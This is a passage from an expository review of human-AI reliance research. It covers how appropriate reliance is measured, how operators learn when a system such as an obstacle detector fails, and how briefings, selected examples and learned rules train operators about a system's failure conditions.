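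*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten defined it by outcome, and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two measured how strongly the technology dominates people's decisions, for better or worse. Researchers measure this with odds ratios, according to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). Sixteen of the 22 studies reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance and 9 relative self-reliance.

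Definitions of over-reliance vary even within the review. Its table of outcomes includes cases where someone who was already wrong agrees with wrong advice, but its formula counts only correct decisions that people changed to incorrect ones. Twenty of the studies used novices, and seven simulated the AI.

None of the measures that Raees and Papangelis list tests whether participants could predict when the system would be right. Four studies asked people to rate their understanding, but such ratings don't test their predictions. The reviewed studies were chosen for their measures of behaviour, so the review doesn't show how often researchers test predictions elsewhere. But it shows that researchers can claim to measure appropriate reliance without testing what people know about the system's errors.

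### Relying the right amount on the wrong cases

An operator may follow a system as often as she should but choose the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate this problem from relying too much or too little overall. Let R be the best result possible with the available information, and B the operator's actual result. Let R_m be the best result possible for someone who follows the system in the same share of disagreements as the operator does. Then

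reliance loss = (R − R_m)/Δ and discrimination loss = (R_m − B)/Δ,

where Δ is the gap between R and the result of the better party alone. For the detector, R is 97.2 and Δ is 97.2 − 95.2 = 2.0. An operator who follows it in a random 62 per cent of disagreements has a reliance loss of 0 and a discrimination loss of about 2. One who always follows it has a reliance loss of 1 and a discrimination loss of 0, and her team does better.

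Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment in which Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions from a law-school admission test. People followed the advice too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance much more, and explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. The main estimate of R treats the outcome of every question as knowable in advance, which exaggerates how well anyone could have done. Guo and colleagues report that a coarser estimate, designed to avoid this problem, supports the same conclusions.

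In another reanalysed experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained little from also using human judgement. Such an experiment is a poor test of whether people know when to rely on a system, because always relying on it is close to the best policy.

### Why one measure can improve without another

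More accurate beliefs change reliance only if they change whether the operator thinks she or the system is better. If her expectations improve from 95 and 85 per cent to 99 and 80, her calibration error disappears but the joint result stays at 97.2 per cent. Better calibration may also fail to improve the joint result where the same cases are difficult for both the person and the system, as in the income-guessing experiment in Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020).

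When a system is usually right, people can also raise their scores by following it more often, without getting better at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice.

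A change in the joint result therefore has several possible explanations. Suppose training raises a team's accuracy from 95.2 to 97.2 per cent. The operators may have learned that the detector does worse in rain at dusk, or they may have become better at the task themselves. Someone who judges 97.2 per cent of scenes correctly could get this result without using the detector. Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, propose that people's own learning, as well as their mental model, leads to appropriate reliance, and they found a relationship between learning and reliance in an experiment with 100 participants. If the screen shows a confidence score, operators may also be responding to that without having learned anything about the conditions.

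A result that stays at 95.2 per cent is just as ambiguous. The operators may have learned nothing, they may know the conditions but lack the time to act, or they may be no better than the detector in rain at dusk.

To separate these explanations, researchers can test operators on new scenes with known outcomes, both before and after training. They should ask operators how likely the detector is to be right before showing them its report or any confidence score. They should also have operators judge some scenes without the detector, and record separately when operators rely on it. If operators get better at predicting the detector's accuracy in rain at dusk while their unaided accuracy stays the same, they have learned about the detector rather than the task.

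## What operators learn from experience alone

Many operators never receive a list of the conditions in which their system fails. They have to learn how its performance varies with conditions from the cases they happen to see, and they see very few cases of any rare condition.

### How many failures an operator meets

Suppose the obstacle detector works in a dry region where 2 per cent of scenes are foggy and the rest are clear. It fails in 20 per cent of the foggy scenes and 1 per cent of the clear ones. Failures in fog then make up

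0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004

of all scenes, or one in 250. After 250 uses, an operator still has a 37 per cent chance (0.996²⁵⁰) of never having met one. She needs 748 uses to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one.

She also learns little from a single failure. In 250 uses she can expect one failure in five foggy scenes and two or three failures in 245 clear ones. If she remembers the failures but not how many scenes of each kind she has seen, the detector will seem less reliable in clear weather. To estimate its reliability in fog with a standard error of 5 points, she needs 64 foggy scenes, or about 3,200 uses.

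These figures assume that she finds out about every failure. If she hears of only one in four, she will learn of a failure in fog once in 1,000 uses. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people get little feedback, they judge a model by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel sure. An operator is likely to feel least sure in fog, so this check, though reasonable in clear weather, would have her judging the detector mainly on the scenes where it works well.

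### Tracking one number

Even with full feedback, people take time to learn how reliable a system is. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, analysed three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which 260 students classified ships on a map with automated advice. Twenty students were excluded because they did not seem to be engaging with the task. For each ship, a student chose one of six types, saw the advice, accepted or rejected it, and learned the right answer. The student then estimated the probability that the next piece of advice would be correct.

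The experimenters changed the accuracy of the advice without telling the students. In the first experiment, it started at 90 per cent for some students and 60 per cent for others, then changed to 75 per cent for everyone after 40 ships. In the second, it stayed at 75 per cent for one group and switched between 95 and 55 per cent every 40 ships for the others. In the third, it fell from 90 per cent to 70, 50 or 30 per cent for 40 ships and then recovered.

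On average, the students' estimates moved towards the true figure but lagged behind and never fully reached it. The latest outcome had a large effect on their estimates. Part of the shortfall may come from the response slider, which started at 50 per cent every time and could have pulled answers towards the middle.

Strickland and colleagues fitted seven models of learning to each student's estimates, along with a baseline in which the student learned nothing. One of the simplest is the delta rule,

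r_t = r_(t−1) + α · (a_t − r_(t−1)).

Here r_t is the estimate after case t, a_t is 1 if the advice was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far each outcome moves the estimate. One error lowers an estimate of 90 per cent to 87.3 per cent when α is 0.03, and to 58.5 per cent when α is 0.35.

The model that fitted best overall runs a slow and a fast delta rule side by side. The person reports the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, since a gap that large suggests that something has changed. For students who started with 90 per cent accurate advice, the average learning rates were 0.03 for the slow rule and 0.35 for the fast one, and the average threshold was 0.31. With those values, someone who starts at 90 per cent would report 87 per cent after one error, 38 per cent after a second error in a row, and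 85 per cent after the next success.

This two-speed model ranked first in seven of the eight groups and second in the other, by a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The best-fitting model varied a good deal between individuals. For 83 per cent of the students, one model fitted clearly better than the others. Among these students, one of the two versions of the delta rule fitted best for 26 to 61 per cent, depending on the group, and the no-learning baseline for 7 to 47 per cent.

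A model that gives every past case equal weight fitted few students. A learner who weighs cases this way adapts very slowly after a long record. Suppose the advice has been right in 190 of 200 cases and its accuracy then drops to 50 per cent. After 20 more cases, the equal-weight estimate is still 91 per cent, while a delta rule with a rate of 0.03 gives about 74 per cent.

The students could not have learned a performance function, because the accuracy of the advice did not depend on any feature of the ships and no visible condition marked the shifts in accuracy. The experiments therefore show how people track a single accuracy rate as it changes.

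An operator who applied the same habit to the detector would do badly. She enters fog with an estimate of 99 per cent for its accuracy, formed in clear weather, but its true accuracy falls to 80 per cent. At a rate of 0.03, her slow estimate takes on average 22 foggy scenes to fall below her own accuracy of 90 per cent, so she relies on the detector throughout any shorter spell of fog. The fast rule would make her briefly wary after each failure, but it would do the same in sunshine. She needs a separate estimate for fog that she keeps from one spell to the next.

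### Remembering similar cases

A different account of learning allows for that. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, use ACT-R, a long-established computer model of human thought. In their version, a person stores each experience with a system as a set of situation cues, the choice she made and the outcome. When she faces a new case, each memory i gets a score

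M_i = log Σ_j t_j^(−d) + noise + m · Σ_k similarity(cue k now, cue k in memory i).

The first term is higher for memories the person formed or used often and recently. In this term, t_j is the time since the j-th use, and d sets how fast memories fade. The last term is higher for memories that resemble the present case, and m sets how much resemblance matters. The model converts the scores into weights with softmax. If outcomes are coded as 1 for success and 0 for failure, the person's expectation is the weighted average of the outcomes she remembers.

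Memories of fog therefore count for more when it is foggy, and the operator can have different expectations in different conditions. The trouble is that she has so few of them. Take her 250 uses again, ignore recency, and suppose that in fog each foggy memory counts ten times as much as a clear one. Her expectation for fog is

(5 × 10 × 0.80 + 245 × 0.99) / (5 × 10 + 245) = 0.958.

The detector was right in four out of five of the foggy cases she remembers, yet she expects it to be right 96 per cent of the time. Her estimate would fall below 90 per cent only if the foggy memories counted about 44 times as much as the others. Giving them too little weight would produce the low resolution that Kelly and colleagues found in their trivia experiment.

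Lebiere and colleagues built the model on data from a visual search task. On each trial, people chose between an automated assistant, which pointed to the target at once but was right only 70 per cent of the time, and a human commander, who was always right but took five seconds. The screen could show how many sensors the automated advice drew on and how old their data were. The model matched people's choices well, and its general estimate of the assistant's performance was comparable to their ratings of the assistant's reliability. But that estimate came from querying the model without specifying a situation, so the match with the ratings does not show that people had learned which cues went with the assistant's errors.

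Strickland and colleagues did not include ACT-R in their comparison. The memory models they tested use past outcomes but not features of the ships. Those features carried no information about the advice, so the experiments could not have shown the main advantage of the ACT-R account even if they had included it.

### Finding a rule among artificial objects

To test whether people can learn by themselves when a system is reliable, researchers need a system whose errors follow a visible rule. Bansal and colleagues built one for their 2019 experiments, in which online workers played a game of checking objects on an assembly line for defects. An AI system called Marvin recommended an answer for each object, and the worker could accept it or press a "compute" button that always gave the right answer.

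| | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worker accepts | gains 4 cents | loses 16 cents |
| Worker computes | 0 | 0 |

The experimenters assigned the defects at random, so nobody could learn to spot them. Workers could only earn money by learning when Marvin was wrong. Accepting pays on average when Marvin's chance p of being right satisfies

4p − 16(1 − p) > 0, so p > 0.8.

If Marvin is right 80 per cent of the time, someone who always accepts earns nothing on average, as does someone who always computes. Someone who knows the boundary perfectly earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents per hundred objects.

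Workers' choices came closer to the best possible policy as they played, though progress could be uneven. For one worker, Marvin failed on every small circle. She first learned to override it on small red circles but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones. She then learned about the blue ones, but made another mistake on a red one before she began overriding Marvin on small circles of any colour. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds. Her early rule was too narrow. Other people's rules may be too broad, or wrong, as some players' beliefs were in Druce and colleagues' study.

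The shape of the boundary affected how well workers did. They earned more when Marvin failed on one combination, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, which may be because there were more rules to consider. If each feature has two possible values, there are 12 rules of the "red and square" type with three features, 40 with five and 180 with ten. For a given number of features, however, workers did better when the single combination included more features, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors being more specific.

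The results on consistency are the most relevant to real systems. When Marvin failed on every object that fitted the rule and on no others, the share of workers making the best choice rose over time towards 100 per cent. The share also rose when Marvin failed on only 85 or 70 per cent of the objects that fitted. At 70 per cent, though, there were more rounds in which fewer than half of the workers trusted Marvin even though it was right. When Marvin failed on 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and 15 per cent of the rest, the share making the best choice hardly rose from about one half.

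The payoffs probably contributed to that last result. When Marvin made errors both inside and outside the rule, accepting its answer outside the rule earned only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, instead of 4, so workers had less to gain from learning the rule. Still, a trained system usually does make errors both inside and outside any set of conditions described in words. The detector's error rates, 20 per cent in fog and 1 per cent elsewhere, differ by much less than Marvin's, which were 85 and 15 per cent.

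In other respects, these workers had an easier task than most operators because the objects had a few plain features, failures were common and they got feedback after every choice. Bansal and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude people who were not trying, which may have made learning look more reliable than it was. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little research has compared how different patterns of AI errors affect people who work with a system.

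### When an update changes the boundary

What operators learn also goes out of date when the developer changes the system. In their paper on updates, Bansal and colleagues define the compatibility of a new version h₂ with an old version h₁ as

C(h₁, h₂) = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right).

The compatibility score is 1 if the new version makes no new errors. Under a second definition, which depends on the user, an update is compatible with a person's mental model if the new version is right whenever she trusted the old version and it was right. A new error in a case she would have checked anyway does not count against the update.

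The difference matters because the score is an average over all cases. In the earlier example, a doctor's program improves from 95 to 98 per cent accuracy. If a tenth of her patients are elderly, the old version was always right about them, and all the new version's errors concern them, then the compatibility score is (95 − 2)/95, or 98 per cent. Yet the program's reliability on elderly patients has fallen from 100 to 80 per cent, and she doesn't check it on those patients.

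Bansal and colleagues tested updates in the assembly-line game. Workers played 150 rounds, and after the 75th Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent. One group received a compatible update, in which the new errors fell within the old boundary. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. Another group received an incompatible update, after which Marvin began to fail on objects it had got right before. The compatible update raised workers' earnings. After the incompatible one, workers did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate version, because they had to learn a new boundary.

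The payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose a worker has learned that Marvin fails on blue squares, which are 20 per cent of objects, and suppose the incompatible version makes all its errors on other objects.

| Marvin's version | What the worker does | Average gain per object |
|---|---|---|
| Old, 80% accurate | Overrides it on blue squares | 3.2 cents |
| Compatible, 85% accurate | Still overrides it on blue squares | 3.2 cents |
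| Incompatible, 85% accurate | Still overrides it on blue squares | 0.2 cents |
| Either new version | Has learned the new boundary | 3.4 cents |

In the third row, she accepts 80 per cent of Marvin's answers. Of every hundred answers, she accepts 65 that are right and 15 that are wrong, so she gains an average of 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object. Once she has learned the new boundary, she makes only 0.2 cents per object more than she did before the update, and until then she loses 3 cents per object. If relearning the boundary took 20 objects, she would need another 300 to make up the loss.

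Ordinary retraining does not prevent this. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version ranked cases better every time, but it was wrong in 24 to 60 per cent of the cases the first had got right. Few developers would multiply their data by 25 in one update, so routine updates may do less damage.

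Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty to the loss they minimise:

L_c = L + λ · D.

D is the new version's loss on the examples that the old version got right, and is zero on all others. A larger λ discourages new errors more strongly. In the tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little drop in accuracy, but high compatibility could lower accuracy a good deal. An operator has no control over this choice. Unless someone tells her what an update changed, she has to discover the new errors one by one, which could take hundreds of uses if they occur only in a rare condition.

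### Cases unlike the training data

Experiments disagree about whether people become more cautious when a case looks unusual, even if they have never seen the system fail on one like it. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), Chiang and Yin's study of covariate shift, *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), found that people relied on the model more when cases came from outside its training distribution, although it performed worse on them.

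Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, found that whether people agreed with a model more or less often on unfamiliar cases depended on the task. A case is unfamiliar when it differs from the model's training data, such as a younger defendant when the model was trained on older ones. When people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, they agreed with the model less often on unfamiliar cases and accepted fewer of its wrong answers on them. When they guessed people's professions from short biographies, they agreed with it more often on unfamiliar cases.

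Operators may be right to rely more on a system where it performs worse, because they may do even worse there on their own. But the results give no reason to expect that the unfamiliarity of a case will be enough to make an operator cautious. She may not notice that the case is unfamiliar to the system, since that depends on training data she has never seen.

### Predicting a classifier from similar images

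An operator might learn more from each case if she could see which other cases the system treats as similar. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, tested this idea with 149 online participants and a classifier that decided whether a photograph was about baseball. In three blocks of 20 photographs, participants gave their own answer for each photograph, predicted the classifier's answer, and were then told what the classifier had answered.

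In the last two blocks, one group also saw the four photographs closest to the target on a two-dimensional map, which the researchers had made by compressing the classifier's 4,096 features. The classifier was right on 14 photographs in every block, so anyone who recognised baseball and always predicted a correct answer from the classifier would have scored about 14.

| Correct predictions out of 20 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
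|---|---|---|---|
| Target photograph only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Similar photographs shown from block 2 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Always predicting that the classifier is right | 14 | 14 | 14 |

People who saw only the targets did worse than this simple strategy, even after 40 cases with feedback. They noticed that the classifier made mistakes but often expected them on the wrong photographs. In an earlier experiment by Bos and colleagues, people also did not learn to predict an image classifier over several trials. Some participants did pick up useful clues. One reported that the field and the uniforms mattered more than bats and gloves.

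The similar photographs helped, and the difference between the groups in the last block was statistically clear, but the group that saw them ended only 0.3 points above the simple strategy. People in that group did better when most of the similar photographs belonged to the class the classifier chose, and worse when few did, so they seem to have used them as a clue to the classifier's answer. The researchers had deliberately picked many targets whose neighbours came from the other class, and the classifier was less accurate on these photographs than in general. Participants also saw only sixty cases, and people might learn more over months of use.

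Seeing the similar photographs also made people worse at the task itself. Those who saw only the targets labelled about 98 per cent of them correctly throughout. The other group's accuracy fell from 99 per cent in the first block to 92 and 93 per cent in the next two. On one photograph, 99 per cent of the first group gave the right label, compared with 56 per cent of the second. An operator who learns to anticipate a system this way may therefore lose some of the independent judgement she needs when it fails.

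## Teaching operators the conditions before use

An operator who learns only from her own cases may use the system hundreds of times before she sees a rare failure, and she may draw the wrong rule from it. A manufacturer that already knows the conditions under which its system fails can teach her before she starts. The simplest way is to tell her those conditions. Other methods use selected examples, rules that software has extracted from data, or a guided review of the system's past actions.

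### Telling operators the condition

In *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, Masalonis (2003) had air traffic controllers look for conflicts between aircraft in a real-time simulation, with the help of an automated aid. The aid was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "free flight" scenarios, where certain aircraft departed from their flight plans. In a short briefing before the experiment, Masalonis told one group that the aid would do worse in those scenarios.

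The briefed controllers trusted the aid less in free flight, as Masalonis had predicted, but overall the two groups performed equally well. The briefed group was more likely both to detect real conflicts and to see conflicts where there were none. Masalonis calls this a bias shift, meaning that people need less evidence before they raise an alarm. Suppose an operator sees 100 scenes with an obstacle and 100 without, and raises the alarm in 80 of the scenes with an obstacle and 20 of those without. If she becomes more cautious and raises it in 90 and 30, she is still right in 160 of the 200 scenes. The change is an improvement only if a missed obstacle is worse than a false alarm, as it usually is in air traffic control and on the road.

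The briefed controllers also reported accepting the aid's judgements without question more often than the unbriefed controllers. This was mostly appropriate, because the aid was usually right. Among the unbriefed controllers, those who trusted the aid more also questioned it less, but Masalonis found no such relationship in the briefed group. A briefing can therefore change people's trust in the aid as intended without a matching change in how they use it.

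### A briefing that helped only under pressure

Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tested a more complicated rule in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*. They asked 16 volunteers with no experience of the work to reroute aircraft around storms. In each scenario, a volunteer had four minutes to choose new routes for five flights. Each flight had six possible routes, each worth up to 1,000 points for good weather, light traffic and short delays. Volunteers could look up the figures for any route, but each figure took three seconds to appear. In most scenarios, a tool also recommended one or three routes.

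The tool had two algorithms, one that worked well for eastbound flights and one that worked well for westbound flights. The recommendations included the best route for four of the five flights when the algorithm matched the direction, and never when it did not. Predicting whether the recommendations would be good therefore required knowing both the algorithm and the direction. Half of the volunteers saw three slides that explained this rule and received a reference card. The rest learned only that the tool's reliability would vary.

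The researchers varied the workload by adding messages to answer and traffic figures to report. The two groups scored about the same when the workload was low, but the trained group scored significantly higher when it was high (p = 0.010). Averaged over both levels, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

The time it takes to check recommendations explains this pattern. Looking up the other five routes for all five flights takes 75 seconds in waiting time alone. Volunteers with time to spare could compare the routes themselves, so they had less need to know whether the tool was reliable. Under high workload, volunteers had to decide which recommendations to accept unchecked, and those who had learned the rule could use it to choose. Both groups performed equally well in scenarios without the tool, so the trained volunteers were probably not just better at rerouting.

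Volunteers also rated how much they had relied on the tool for each flight, on a ten-point scale. The average rating was 6.5 when the recommendations were good and 4.1 when they were poor, and this gap was wider in the trained group. The volunteers gave these ratings after choosing a route, so some may have relied on the tool less because they had seen that its suggestion was poor.

Woroch and colleagues deliberately described the tool's reliability in words instead of percentages. They cite a 2002 study by Wiegmann in which some people who heard that an aid was 80 per cent reliable agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. If there are two possible answers and a person picks at random which advice to reject, she will be right in only

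0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent

of cases, whereas accepting all the advice would give her 80. A percentage is therefore of little use to an operator unless she also knows what to do with it.

In a follow-up study, *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools*, Woroch and Zingale (2019) tested whether practice during the lesson matters. The original volunteers had tried out the software between slides. Eight new volunteers received the same information in slides with extra screenshots but no practice between them. The interactive training led to better scores in the first practice scenario, but Woroch and Zingale found no evidence that it improved performance in the main task. However, a comparison of two groups of eight could easily miss a benefit, because the true difference would have to be about 1.5 standard deviations for the test to detect it four times out of five.

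### Selecting examples that correct a habit

A briefing requires somebody to put the condition into words. Alternatively, operators can study a few cases and work out the condition themselves. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents a method for choosing these cases. The method assumes that a person starts with a habit, such as letting the system decide whenever she feels unsure, and that each example she studies replaces this habit for similar cases.

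In this model, the software chooses which examples to teach, and each example i has a neighbourhood of all cases z whose similarity to it, K(z, z_i), exceeds a threshold γ_i. When a new case falls into one or more neighbourhoods, the person takes a vote among the corresponding examples, giving more weight to those most similar to the case. When it falls into none, the person follows their old habit.

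1. For every case in a collection with known answers, it works out whether the person or the system is more likely to be right.
2. It predicts what the person would do in each case if she followed her habit, and adds up the resulting errors.
3. It repeats the sum for each possible new example and neighbourhood, as if she had learned that example too. It can rule out neighbourhoods in which too many cases call for the opposite decision.
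4. It adds the example that removes the most errors and returns to step 3 until it has enough examples.

Which example would help an operator of the obstacle detector most depends on when she already relies on it. If she relies on it everywhere, an example of a wet road that reflects lamps will teach her to judge such scenes herself, which prevents 28 errors per thousand cases. If she already judges every scene in rain at dusk herself, that example prevents no errors. An example of a wet road that doesn't reflect lamps would help her more, because relying on the detector in such scenes would prevent 8 errors per thousand cases.

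Mozannar and colleagues prove that picking the best example at each step removes at least 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent, of the loss that the best set of the same size would remove, though it does not always produce the best set. The proof requires that all the cases in a neighbourhood call for the same decision and that people learn as the model describes.

The method also needs data about the people it teaches. In one simulation, learners' accuracy after 30 examples was 6.4 percentage points below the best achievable when the software had information on both the learner's habit and where the learner made errors. The gap was 6.9 points without information on the habit, but 13.5 without information on where the learner made errors.

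### What people learned from nine examples

Mozannar and colleagues then tested the method on 150 online workers, 50 in each of three groups. The workers answered questions about short passages from Wikipedia and could press a button to let an AI system answer instead. The researchers simulated the system so that they would know the correct lessons, making it always right on some of eleven topics, such as football or music, and always wrong on the others.

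One group studied nine examples chosen by the new method. For each one, they answered the question, learned whether they and the AI were right, and saw two contrasting examples and some words typical of the topic. They then wrote a rule about when to use the AI. A second group studied examples chosen with LIME, an older technique that highlights the words that most influence a model's answer. Both groups could reread their rules during the test but could not see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. A third group had no lessons but could see the AI's answer first.

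The AI was right on seven of the test's fifteen questions. The scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the wording of an answer matches the correct answer.

| Group | All questions | Questions the person answered | Questions left to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples chosen by the new method | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| Examples chosen with LIME | 52.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 |
| No lessons, AI's answer visible | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |

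The lessons did not clearly improve the overall result. People who studied the new method's examples did better on the questions they answered themselves, but they relied on the AI for more of the questions it got wrong than people without lessons did. The comparison was unequal because only people without lessons could reject an answer that looked wrong.

Half of the 50 people taught by the new method wrote the correct rules, compared with 14 of the 50 taught with LIME. Of the other 25 taught by the new method, 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong property, such as the type of question, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. Those with correct rules scored 62.8 overall and the rest scored 53.5. This difference is statistically significant, but it does not prove that the rules caused it, because careful people may both write better rules and answer more questions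 correctly.

Even people who wrote the correct rules did not always follow them. They scored only 53.4 on the questions they left to the AI, although the AI had a perfect score on every topic where it was reliable. Part of their difficulty was applying what they knew. The simulated AI also had an unusually clear boundary between the topics where it was reliable and those where it was not.

### Examples that change one thing

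Two examples that differ in one respect can show what a system's answer depends on. In *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2021) studied a system that answers questions about photographs. They made each pair of examples by removing part of a photograph and letting software fill the gap with background. When they removed the racket from a picture of a tennis player, for example, the system changed its answer about which sport this was from tennis to baseball.

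Online workers first saw the system's answer to a question about one photograph. Most groups then saw two more examples, and all the workers predicted whether the system would answer the same question correctly for a new photograph. For two groups, the examples were edited versions of the original photograph, one missing a part that was important for answering the question and the other missing an unimportant part. The researchers chose these parts for one group using records of where people look, and for the other using the system's internal attention values, which indicate how much weight it gives to each part.

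| Extra examples | Correct predictions when the system was right | Correct predictions when it was wrong | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 45.6% | 58.0% |
| Random photographs and questions | 78.3% | 46.3% | 62.3% |
| Edits based on where people look | 73.1% | 54.5% | 63.8% |
| Edits based on the system's attention | 77.2% | 42.8% | 60.0% |
| Real photographs with a different correct answer | 85.9% | 43.8% | 64.9% |

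Alipour and colleagues judge the examples by the last column, in which a person who always predicts success would get 50 per cent. Real photographs worked best by that measure, but only the edits based on where people look made people better at predicting the system's errors. Compared with random examples, those edits made people better at predicting errors but worse at predicting correct answers. On average, people were only 1.5 points better, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.9 points even if all the predictions were independent. Much of the effect may therefore be a bias shift like the one Masalonis found, with people becoming more suspicious of the system in general.

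The edits based on the system's own attention were worse than random examples. This is a practical problem because people had to mark the important parts of each photograph before the better edits could be made.

### Rules that software extracts from data

Only half of the people in the 2021 experiment wrote correct rules for themselves, so Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated the whole process of writing rules for them in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. They first recorded how people did a task without the AI, and when people who had the AI relied on it. Their software then looked for regions of feature space where people should change their behaviour. Domino and similar methods instead look for regions where the system errs, but people may already override it there.

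Each region has a centre c, a radius γ and a weight w_k for each feature k. In simplified form, an image with features e belongs to the region if

Σ_k w_k² · (e_k − c_k)² < γ².

The software adjusts these numbers to maximise the gain. The gain is the total loss from people's present behaviour in the region minus the loss if everyone there followed a single instruction, either "use the AI" or "ignore it". Each region must also be neither too small nor too large, and the instruction must be right for most of the cases in it.

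A language model then writes a first description of the region, using captions of 15 images from inside it and 5 from outside. The software finds the image outside the region that fits this description best and the image inside that fits it worst. It adds both to the lists, and the model writes a new description. In one example, the region contained motorways at night with no cars. The first description left out the absence of cars, because captions rarely mention that there are none. The software then found a busy city street that fitted the description too well, and the final version specified an uncongested motorway.

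People learn these rules through a process called onboarding. In each lesson, they judge a case from one region and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then see the region's description, more images from it, the recommended action, and how well people and the AI do there. At the end, they repeat any lessons they got wrong.

### Whether the learned rules helped

The team tested onboarding on two tasks. In the first, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. In the second, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model that is now outdated. Each group had about 50 people. During the test, some people also saw on-screen recommendations on whether to use the AI for the current case.

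| Share of correct answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After lessons, with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests) but had no measurable effect on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. GPT-3.5 was about 20 points better than the participants, so participants had less to gain from using their own judgement. It also explained its answers, and some of these explanations already included statements of uncertainty.

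Adding recommendations to the lessons did not help further. On the traffic-light task, people who had both lessons and recommendations used the AI's answer in 66.5 per cent of cases, compared with 25.5 per cent for people who had only lessons. But they were no more accurate, and they took longer to make each decision.

The traffic-light result does not show that the new regions were responsible. Another group, whose lessons were shorter, used regions from Domino and had no descriptions, reached 80.4 per cent. That is 2.2 points below the group with full lessons, but the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points. In a separate test, the team planted regions in which simulated people or a simulated AI did well or badly, and the software hardly recovered them. On a scale where chance gives 0 and a perfect match gives 1, it scored 0.02 for traffic scenes, 0.07 for everyday photographs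 and 0.17 for exam questions. A region can still produce a helpful rule if it overlaps with a real weakness, but these scores are a reason not to rely on the descriptions to explain when the system fails.

The experiment also did not test whether people could predict the AI's errors after the lessons, so practice at the task may account for some of the gain.

### What makes a description useful

The people without lessons also had a card listing the AI's accuracy under several conditions, so the 5.4 points measure what the lessons added to a written statement. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* proposes three requirements for such statements. They should be actionable, so that people can tell whether to rely on the system and how to override it if it is wrong. They should be simple enough to interpret and remember. They should also be significant, meaning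 that they describe a common behaviour or one with serious consequences.

Several entries on the traffic-light card fail the first test. The AI was right in 90 per cent of images with more than five traffic lights, 62 per cent of those with one to four, and 86 per cent of those with none. To use these large differences, a person would have to know how many traffic lights an image contains, but the task is to find out whether it contains any. A person could more easily see whether the photograph showed daytime, cars or pedestrians, but the card's figures for these conditions were all within 5 percentage points of the AI's average of 78 per cent. The card therefore gave little help in deciding when to rely on the AI, although everything on it may have been true.

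An operator can't tell when the warning that an obstacle detector is "less reliable when obstacles are small" applies, because she would already have to know about the obstacle. A more useful instruction is "On wet roads that reflect lamps, check the road yourself when the detector reports it clear." She can see the reflections before she knows whether the road is clear, and she knows that the error to watch for is a missed obstacle.

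### Reviewing what the system did

Operators can also study a system's behaviour after they have used it. Druce and colleagues first tried this in a StarCraft II mission where the player commanded two groups of soldiers and could hand one over to an agent. The agent needed many tactics to do well. Participants had about an hour with the explanations, and the team concluded that this was too little time to explain all the agent's behaviour to people without a background in AI.

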